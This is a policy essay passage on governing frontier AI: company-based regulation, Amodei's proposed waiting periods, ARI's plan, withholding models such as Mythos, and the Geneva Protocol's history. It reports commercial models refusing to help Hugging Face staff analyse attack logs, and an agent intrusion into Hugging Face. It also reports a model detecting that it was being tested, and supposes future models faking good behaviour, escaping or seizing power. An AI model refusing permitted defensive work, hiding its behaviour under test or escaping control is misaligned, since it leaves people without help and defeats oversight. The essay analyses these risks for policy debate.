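Some researchers are sceptical. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology described AI companies as jumping on a "hype train", as Scientific American reported, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw no real cause for concern. Doubts about the code figures are reasonable, since a company can write eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. METR's estimate is stronger evidence because it measures what the models can do, but it comes from one partly redacted study of one company and covers well-specified tasks. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* finds the evidence less clear for "research taste", the judgement about which ideas are worth trying. Models without it could make research much faster while still depending on people for direction.

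### Regulating the company

Internal use is hard to regulate model by model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers as companies. The duties would begin when a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a threshold, whatever the properties of any one model. They think this would cover five to ten firms in the United States.

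Their main target is training compute. A threshold based on training compute doesn't include the computing a model uses while it runs. Shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers and does better the longer it runs. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

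Even training compute is difficult to count. Developers use AI to generate training data, and a regulator would have to decide whether to include the compute used for that. If a run fails and the company restarts it from an earlier point, the regulator would also have to decide whether to count the repeated part twice. In the hardest case that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the company uses that design to train an equally dangerous model below the threshold. Lawmakers could decide that the new model counts because its design came from a model above the threshold, but then they would also need a rule for designs that a person and a model worked out together.

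Rules on particular uses don't solve the problem either. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that these rules can burden developers as much as rules on models do, because customers who face compliance costs buy less AI.

A law that regulates the company rather than the model avoids most of these questions. Regulators could examine how the company protects its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. They could also monitor a model during training, when dangerous properties are most likely to appear and are hardest to measure. Regulators already supervise banks this way, partly because banks' products change too quickly to be approved one by one.

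The obvious weakness of Ball and Ramakrishnan's method is that it could miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. If Barnett's estimates of algorithmic progress are right, doing so will become easier every year. But Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that their method should be the only one, and it suits the present, when frontier training still costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Their proposal establishes which companies are covered but little else, and leaves open what those companies would have to do.

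### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed what the duties should be. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues for slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises its three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, powerful agents with the wrong goals might take over large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He has an interest in how the public sees AI, but he made this forecast two months after the Hugging Face breach.

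On 30 November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, maintains that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI and govern it, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks whenever it started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
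- **Tests and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Officials could block a release and also internal training or use, under a defined procedure, if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, an arrangement modelled on bank supervision.
- **A waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
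- **Capability thresholds.** Officials could stop a company from training or deploying a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no actual levels.

The power to stop internal use would go beyond any current state law. Amodei would also let officials block training, so he accepts a limit on accumulation in some cases. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits as well. But Amodei calls a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

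Anthropic is trying some of this itself. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and says no incident prompted the delay. It has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the releases will resume when the company's tools for detecting misuse improve. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work. Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computers with tightly restricted access, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports.

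Amodei presents these measures as experiments, and the company could drop any of them at any time. He says that nobody should rely on big technology companies to regulate themselves.

### The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, had published a similar plan in August. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* defines "deployment" as both internal and external use, so every duty that begins at deployment also applies to models used only internally. The plan covers developers that have started to train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably prefer the second condition to the first.

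ARI is more precise than Amodei about who could stop a company. A few named senior officials could order an immediate halt to development, internal deployment or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or about to happen. The directive against Anthropic in June lasted 18 days without a judge approving it. Under ARI's plan, the Commerce Department would have had to defend it in court within three days.

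That standard of proof could be too high for a model kept in-house. Amodei would let officials act when a risk was unacceptable, which may be long before harm is imminent. ARI partly makes up for the high standard by requiring each company to write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop. If the company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they settled it.

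For AI research done by AI, ARI proposes reporting to the government, whereas Amodei proposes a delay. Under ARI's proposal, companies would report confidentially every quarter on how far they had automated their research and how people supervised it, and would report any major change within four business days. Officials would know that a company was speeding up, but the reports alone wouldn't slow it down.

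Neither plan would do much about Ferret's list of 400 flaws. Ferret's developer would have to assess the model before using it in-house, and embedded evaluators would probably find out about the list. But Amodei's waiting period only restricts work on the next model. Ferret could start searching other firms' software on its first day, and the developer could describe the search as security work.

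### How much would a short wait change?

Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. During those two weeks, its staff can't use a model that advances the frontier for research meant to make future models more capable. They can use it for safety and security work once they have checked that this is safe. They can also continue capability research with older models, so the company loses only the extra speed the new model would have given it.

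Suppose the next generation would take 180 days of research with the old model. If the new model makes research s times as fast, the work would take 180/s days. If the developer must wait W days before using the new model internally, it does W days of the work with the old model and the rest s times as fast with the new one. The total is then W + (180 − W)/s days, so the wait delays the next generation by W(1 − 1/s) days.

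| How much faster the new model makes research | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 120 days | 125 | 140 | 150 |
| 2 times | 90 days | 97 | 120 | 135 |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 | 72 | 99 |

A short wait would do very little to slow AI development today. The first row is probably closest to the present. METR found that Anthropic's progress had about doubled over a year, and the company released several models in that time, so the gain from one model to the next was presumably smaller. At that rate, the 14-day wait delays progress by about five days. A 90-day wait delays it by only 30 days, less than the six weeks by which Anthropic has just delayed its next model.

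The wait has much more effect if a new model suddenly makes research ten times as fast. A 90-day wait would then keep the next generation more than three months away instead of two and a half weeks. It would also limit the number of times one model could help build the next to about four a year, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the idea to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison seems fair, since a control rod also matters most when the reaction is speeding up.

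The benefit depends on what people learn during the wait. If a model can detect that it is being tested, as Astra often could, 90 days of tests may not reveal much. The agency could extend the wait, but it would need some idea of what it hoped to learn.

A company could also avoid the rule by making the kind of small changes that Kwon and Casper describe, none of which would count as making a model "much more capable". It may be hard to separate safety research from forbidden research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. A law would have to specify whether a rival that buys access to the new model must wait as well.

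Some critics think Amodei's whole approach is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Their bill would limit accumulation permanently, whereas a waiting period would only slow it.

### Who would do the checking?

Other critics suspect Anthropic's motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to benefit the firms they are supposed to restrain. Commentators repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argued that the outside evaluators would come from organisations with close ties to Anthropic and its funders. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of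 an AI video start-up, said large companies with plenty of lawyers would end up writing the rules and shutting others out.

Parts of the plan don't fit this account very well. Small companies would be exempt, at least until they reached the frontier. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would block most stricter state laws, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the regulations. An established company looking for protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. A waiting period is also the biggest setback for the company whose new model speeds up research the most.

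But that company might be Google. The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, so a limit could help Anthropic keep up. Nobody outside Anthropic can establish its motives, and a rule can be sound even if its author benefits from it.

The worry about evaluators is more practical. Anthropic invited METR in, and METR's published findings were heavily redacted. That arrangement is weak even if everyone involved behaved well. ARI proposes a better one, in which government examiners would do all the checking at first. Accredited private firms could join later, and in the final phase the government would choose one of the two firms that examined each kind of risk. Officials would always decide whether a company's safety standards were good enough and would keep doing some examinations themselves.

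Mowshowitz, by contrast, worries that the checks will make no difference. He supports risk reports and outside tests, but points out that the major companies already test their models and that a bad result doesn't force them to do anything. He doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate one that it treats as the real one. He adds that the companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, in order to protect their trade secrets.

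Legal powers would deal with some of this. Companies can refuse evaluators today, but they could not refuse an inspector with a right of entry, and test results would matter more if an official could block a model because of them. ARI's minimum standards would also stop companies from deciding for themselves what counts as a pass. Congress would first have to pass a law, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that even a Democratic majority might get a cold response from the White House.

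Neither plan specifies what result would lead an official to refuse approval. Amodei leaves the capability thresholds to an agency, and ARI leaves the standards to a regulator. If the agency or regulator can't define a dangerous result in advance, it will be under pressure to approve a model that its developer badly wants to use, and to argue about the danger later.

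## The case against holding capabilities back

If a law makes release slow or uncertain but doesn't restrict internal use, companies will tend to keep their best models in-house for longer, and the law will have helped create the kind of stockpile its supporters fear. Some people who make this argument want faster progress. Others are as worried about losing control of AI as Amodei is, and would rather a powerful model be available to the public than only to its developer.

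### Too late at the point of release

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from about June 2026, starts from a cycle in which each in-house model helps build a more capable successor. One of these successors may eventually be able to seize power, for its own goals or for a few people. It might act only after its release, when it can reach more of the world, but an earlier model working inside the company will already have shaped its goals.

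On this view, a test just before release comes too late. The author also doubts that anyone could prevent the release of such a system. It might fake good behaviour during the tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. Competition would push its owner to release it, and if the owner resisted, the system might escape or someone might steal and publish it.

Delaying release also does harm. If the public sees only models that are many months old, voters and legislators will underestimate what AI can do and react too slowly. Whoever has the newest models gains power over everyone else, and outside researchers can't use those models or study them. The author doubts that sharing a model with a few partners would fix much of this, because people learn what a model can do when everyone has it.

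The tentative recommendation is not to delay public release without also slowing development and internal use. Ideally, companies would release a model before using it for AI research, the reverse of what they do now. Amodei's waiting period, during which a company's researchers couldn't use a new model to build the next one, could have this effect if the company could release the model in that time.

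The author lists the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 among the laws that could widen the gap. SB 53 seems unlikely to do so, because a company can write a transparency report while it finishes its other preparations. The criticism applies much better to the June directive and the limits on GPT-5.6, although the directive also restricted some internal use.

The argument about inherited goals depends on AI that can do most AI research without people and pass its goals on, which nobody has publicly demonstrated. For a model without that ability, the decision whether to release it depends more on the risk of misuse. The author concedes that delaying release probably reduces that risk in the short run, but calls the effect over the next one to five years unclear. Releasing a model also lets rivals use it for their own research or train copies on its answers, which the author thinks may be the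 biggest drawback of release.

### Five sources of an access gap

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from the same period, is about a narrower group, the safety researchers, auditors and other outsiders whose work could make AI go better. Its author thinks these people could soon direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour, but only if they can use models as good as those inside the companies. The post gives five reasons they might not get this access, starting with the one the author expects to matter most.

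1. The company never releases its best model, or shares it only with partners such as the military.
2. It releases the model eventually, but staff have it months earlier.
3. The public version has safeguards that refuse some requests, while staff can use a version without them.
4. Outsiders can't afford to run the model as heavily as staff do, or the company limits how much they can use it.
5. Staff can train the model further for their own tasks, and outsiders can't.

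The author didn't think safeguards were getting in the way yet, but several researchers who replied disagreed. One said that cyber safeguards had become a huge problem for research on keeping AI systems under control, and another said that Claude Fable 5 often blocked ordinary strategy research. So the third item may deserve a higher ranking.

The second item gets worse if progress accelerates. The post illustrates this with a forecast of how many times faster software research will go with AI than without it.

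| Forecast date | Insiders | Outsiders with models three months old | Outsiders with models six months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

Under one set of guesses about a very rapid take-off, a three-month lag would make insiders 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028 and 20 times as fast by May 2029. The author expects these figures to overstate the gap because outsiders do other kinds of work. If the speed-up grew at a constant percentage rate, the ratio would stay the same. A fixed delay is therefore much more worrying to people who expect AI to accelerate its own development.

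This author wants good access for perhaps a few dozen organisations, which a law on release could allow as an exception. AI Futures Notes would consider that a poor substitute for general release.

### The months in which a model pays for itself

Delay also costs the developer money. Dean Ball, who joined Ramakrishnan in arguing for regulating companies rather than models, wrote after the government's interventions in June that a company recoups a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after broad release, before competitors catch up and prices fall (extract on the software developer Willison's blog, 2026). He adds that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved customers.

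If a model earns its best returns for 26 weeks, a four-week delay takes away about 15 per cent of that period. This assumes that competitors keep to their own schedules. A rule that delayed every company equally would mostly postpone the period, although foreign developers and publishers of free models would still have more time to catch up. Ball's point is therefore strongest against orders aimed at a single company. Such orders also make internal use relatively more attractive, because a company that can't sell access to a model can still use it to help build the next one.

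### How governments hoard software flaws

Governments have long held back some capabilities that would protect people if shared. Intelligence agencies look for flaws in common software and keep some of them for spying, without telling the software's maker. This preserves a way into their targets' computers but leaves everyone else who runs the software exposed, including the agencies' own citizens.

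The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from the Obama administration, to decide whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. Its 2017 charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in keeping the flaw. Representatives of several agencies consider how widely the software is used, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence. The National Security Agency runs the secretariat, as Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* notes, even though it is one of the agencies with most to gain from keeping flaws secret.

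Outsiders can hardly tell how well this process works. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. Ten of these came from reconsidering earlier years' cases, so the process does sometimes release flaws after a delay. The office didn't know how many of the 39 had been fixed, and the number of flaws the government kept is secret. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that agencies can exclude some flaws from review altogether, and that the office had published only this one report, although the law required reports going back to 2018.

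The best-known failure involved EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The agency had reportedly used it for more than five years. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to leak NSA hacking tools (Dark Reading, *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, 2017). In April 2017 the group published EternalBlue, which let criminals and governments use it for free. On 12 May a program called WannaCry used it to spread from computer to computer, locking files and demanding payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

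Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, two months before the WannaCry attack, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. The attack worked because so many organisations hadn't installed the patch. An earlier warning would have given them years instead of weeks to do so, which supports the critics of hoarding vulnerabilities. But slow patching is also a reason to give defenders time before an attack tool becomes public.

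When an agency keeps a flaw secret, the protection it withholds depends on whether anyone else would have found the flaw. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined more than 200 secret flaws that had working attacks. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average after discovery, though a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a given stock within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied a different set of flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, and estimated that a second party found the same flaw 15 to 20 per cent of the time.

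If others publicly reported Ferret's 400 flaws at the rate RAND found, they would report about 23 of them in a year. On the higher estimate, others would find 60 to 80. The low figure gives some reassurance to an agency that keeps flaws secret, but it can't include rivals that find the same flaws and also keep them secret. Both estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching. If several companies' models now read the same code, a secret flaw probably won't stay secret for nearly seven years.

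### Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced a similar choice with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it announced the model but declined to release it to the public because it feared large AI-driven cyberattacks, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. It gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, these were eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

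Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws between them by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and use. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated as serious and confirmed that about 91 per cent were real flaws, but that only 62 per cent were serious.

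Repairs came much more slowly. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports less quickly. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the current version of the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
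|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true figures are probably a little better. But a patch helps only the users who install it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the totals include findings from other Claude models, and that in November Anthropic stopped counting many reports that had turned out to be duplicates.

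The programme also creates its own stockpile. By November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says many real flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. It holds them to get them fixed, and it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check what it had and when. This is far more open than the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but the list would still be as valuable to a thief as Ferret's.

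Most of the world's defenders were outside the programme. The UK's AI Security Institute could test the model, but European regulators were largely excluded, according to CSO Online (2026), citing Politico. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) reported that several large American banks had access in late April, while senior European sources knew of no European bank that did. An insider told Reuters that European banks might get access within days or weeks, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). They were still waiting on 19 May. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that day that Anthropic would instead brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system.

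Members of a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They reportedly didn't use it for hacking, and Anthropic said it was investigating a possible breach through a supplier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). For at least a few weeks, a few hobbyists had a tool that Europe's banks couldn't get.

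In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic admits that the first group included few organisations from power, water and healthcare, and estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the best available tools. Two hundred partners are a small fraction of that number, although a partner such as Microsoft can protect a vast number of users with a single update.

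The best evidence for wider access may come from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale. Within three weeks of the launch of a security tool based on it, business customers had used the tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code, which they can do without waiting for volunteers. The result is therefore a poor way to compare the model with the stronger one, but it suggests that repairs depend heavily on getting a tool to whoever owns the code.

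### Who waits longest

Whether it makes sense to withhold a model depends on whom the delay affects. Commey (2026) analyzes this mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A developer with a finished model can keep it under controlled access, give selected defenders a head start and then publish the weights, or publish them at once, with or without serious safeguards. If the developer restricts the model, other people look for a substitute, whether by stealing the weights, building something similar, or waiting for a rival's release.

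Each group finds a substitute for the model at a constant yearly rate λ, so it waits 1/λ years on average and has a substitute by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Immediate release raises that probability to 100 per cent, so it adds the difference, e^(−λt), multiplied by how useful the model is to the group.

The table uses Commey's baseline rates for capable attackers and for defenders, with a one-year horizon and a model that is equally useful to everyone. It sets the rate for opportunistic attackers, such as bored teenagers, to zero because they have almost no way to find a substitute.

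| Group | λ | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0 | No substitute | 0% | 100 points |

In this case, a restriction delays defenders more than it delays the capable attackers it is probably aimed at, such as spies and organised criminals. But opportunists gain the most from release, so a government that worries mainly about them should still withhold the model. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than capable attackers do. If λ, the rate of finding substitutes, is 0.2 for capable attackers and 1.5 for defenders, those attackers gain 3.7 times as much from release as defenders do.

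To compare policies, Commey adds up the benefits and harms over time:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

W is the total value to society, b(t) the flow of benefits, H(t) the flow of harm, and ρ the discount rate. I is a single term for irreversible losses, and is normally larger for published weights. Controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse would be severe and capable attackers are slow to find substitutes. Publication with safeguards does better when attackers are fast and many independent defenders would make good use of the model. If a hostile state already has an equivalent, withholding the model does not weaken that state and may deprive defenders of a tool, so only the danger from other attackers could justify it.

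Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of values. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values chosen and nobody has measured the real rates. When Commey widened the range, the share for controlled access rose to 32 per cent. The model is more useful as a list of what a developer should have to estimate before claiming that a delay improves safety.

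An incident in July fits the worry about defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Commey cautions against reading too much into this case, since nobody knows how often such refusals happen. But the attacking agents had been running with reduced safeguards, while the models that refused to help the victim had full ones.

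### Head starts and releases that nobody can undo

Supporters of withholding can answer that a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release, because a company can end a delay at any time but can't retrieve weights that people have downloaded. This is a strong argument against publishing weights. It is weaker against selling access through a website, because the company can switch that access off, as Anthropic did within a day when Commerce ordered it to. AI Futures Notes focuses mostly on public access, which a company can provide without publishing weights. But switching a service off doesn't undo attacks that customers have already carried out with it.

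They can also say that defenders need to go first. Willison (2026), who had no stake in the programme, accepted this argument in April in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, because he expected similar abilities to spread soon. Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly, and in June that many competitors would have one within six to twelve months. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July that the best open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Holding a model back therefore gives defenders a useful but short head start.

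Commey models the chance that a defender finishes its repairs before capable attackers find a substitute for the withheld AI model and before that model goes public. With his baseline rates, in which a selected defender takes about five months on average to finish repairs, a one-year head start succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A head start of nine weeks, roughly the time between the launch of Glasswing and the public launch of Fable 5, succeeds 33 per cent of the time. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, even a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and a longer one would barely help. Commey would therefore tie the length of a head start to tested patches and protected systems rather than to a date. A developer that wanted to keep its model private could let the repairs drag on, so the law would probably need a final deadline too.

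The case for withholding is stronger in biology, where no quick patch exists. AI Futures Notes accepts that attackers probably have a larger advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, and suggests that refusing dangerous requests hinders defenders less in biology. A company could then release most of the model and withhold only those answers, at least while it keeps the weights private.

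## Do bans on use hold while stockpiles remain?

A company that keeps a model private and blocks its most dangerous answers has restricted how the model is used, but it still has everything it would need to lift the restrictions. Governments have long made similar arrangements for weapons. They have tried both bans on use and bans on stockpiles for poison gas and landmines, so these two weapons allow the best comparison.

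### What the Geneva Protocol left out

Members of the Geneva Protocol of 1925 agreed not to use poison gas or germs against each other in war. They could still develop new gases and make and store as much gas as they liked, and the protocol provided for no inspections.

Diplomats had disagreed about whether a ban on using poison gas could hold while countries kept stockpiles. At the League of Nations in 1920, the French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns. The League's military advisers thought peacetime limits on production wouldn't restrain anyone in a war, and they ruled out a ban on laboratory research.

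Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, traces how a conference on the arms trade settled for a ban on use alone. The American delegation had proposed a ban on exporting gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them helpless against neighbours who could make their own. Delegates also had no good way to tell gas meant for war from chemicals meant for factories, and the Soviet Union, which had a large army to equip, stayed away. A promise not to use gas avoided most of these problems because it imposed the same obligation on every country and did not restrict trade.

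The Protocol's promise was also conditional. Members agreed to be bound "as between themselves", which Zanders reads as a contract that let one side answer with gas if the other broke it. It didn't protect colonies, rebels or countries that hadn't joined. Many governments, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, spelled out the conditions in formal reservations when they ratified. They had in effect promised not to use gas first, and each needed its own stock to be able to retaliate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, also describes the Protocol as a no-first-use agreement.

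### The record in war

| War | Did the Protocol apply between the two sides? | Could the opponent answer with gas? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No | Italy used mustard gas from the air |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | No, Japan hadn't ratified | Hardly | Japan used gas repeatedly |
| Japan against the United States, 1941–45 | No, neither had ratified | Yes | Almost no use |
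| Germany against Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | Neither side used gas in battle |
| Germany against the Soviet Union, 1941–45 | Yes | Yes | A few German attacks on people trapped underground |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980–88 | Yes | Not at first | Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents |

Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928 without reservation. Ethiopia joined on 7 October 1935, four days after Italian troops invaded. From December, Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas in bombs and sprayed it over soldiers and villages, and the Italian government later defended this as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. The League of Nations had imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but they left out oil, and members lifted them in July 1936.

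Japan signed the Protocol but didn't ratify it until 1970. Its army used gas in China throughout the war, at first mostly irritants and later also mustard gas and lewisite, which blister the skin and lungs. In June 1942 President Roosevelt warned that the United States would retaliate in kind if this continued. Japan kept using gas in China and the United States didn't retaliate, but Japan used hardly any gas against American forces.

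In Europe both sides had prepared for gas, and Britain had handed out about 38 million masks by the time the Second World War began. Germany later made some 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies had. Neither side used gas on the other's armies or cities, apart from incidents such as Germany's 1942 attack on Soviet soldiers and civilians hiding in a Crimean quarry.

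Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and added tabun in 1984. Iraqi gas killed or injured about 100,000 Iranian soldiers during the war. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft also gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, killing up to 5,000 people, most of them civilians. UN experts had confirmed in 1984 that gas was being used, but the Security Council did not punish Iraq for it before the war ended.

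### Why some armies left their gas in storage

These outcomes correlate much more strongly with the opponent's ability to retaliate in kind than with whether the Protocol applied. Japan is the clearest example. Its army had no treaty obligation and used gas from the same stockpile freely against the Chinese but almost never against the Americans. Similarly, Iraq had gassed Iranians and Kurds but did not use gas in 1991 against an American-led coalition that had threatened a devastating response.

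The fear of retaliation could deter even if it was mistaken. In 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist at IG Farben, reportedly told Hitler that other countries could probably make the nerve agent tabun too. The Allies didn't know about tabun until the last weeks of the war. Secrecy about stocks seems to have helped prevent an attack, but it could equally have led Germany to attack if Ambros had guessed correctly that the Allies had no tabun.

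Another explanation is that the armies weren't ready. Gas slows an attacker who has to cross the ground he has poisoned, and the German army depended on horses, which are hard to protect. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argued in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) that most officers had never made gas part of how they expected to fight, and that this explains their restraint better than the treaty or the military balance. This explanation fits Germany well in 1940, when gas would have slowed a fast campaign. It fits Britain less well that summer, when commanders planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on English beaches, which would have broken Britain's promise not to use gas first.

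The third possible explanation is moral disgust. It can hardly account on its own for Hitler's restraint in battle, since his government was murdering people with gas in extermination camps at the time. But it helps to explain why the United States used no lethal gas in Korea, even though it had large stocks, had not ratified the Protocol and faced enemies with little ability to retaliate. Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the stigma also discouraged officers from planning for gas. If he is right, the taboo caused some of the unreadiness that Legro described.

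Retaliation is still the strongest of the three, at least in determining who was gassed. But six wars are a small sample, and historians remember the ones in which gas was used or widely expected. The Protocol probably helped by giving both sides an obvious limit of zero, which they could keep to even if they couldn't negotiate. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" raises the question of how much and where.

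### Destroying the stocks

By the late 1980s Iraq had shown that the Protocol did little to protect a country that had no gas of its own. According to Zanders, the delegates of 1925 already saw that only a worldwide ban on making the weapons could remove the threat for everyone, but their conference had no mandate to negotiate one. Governments agreed on such a ban for biological weapons in 1972 and for gas twenty years later.

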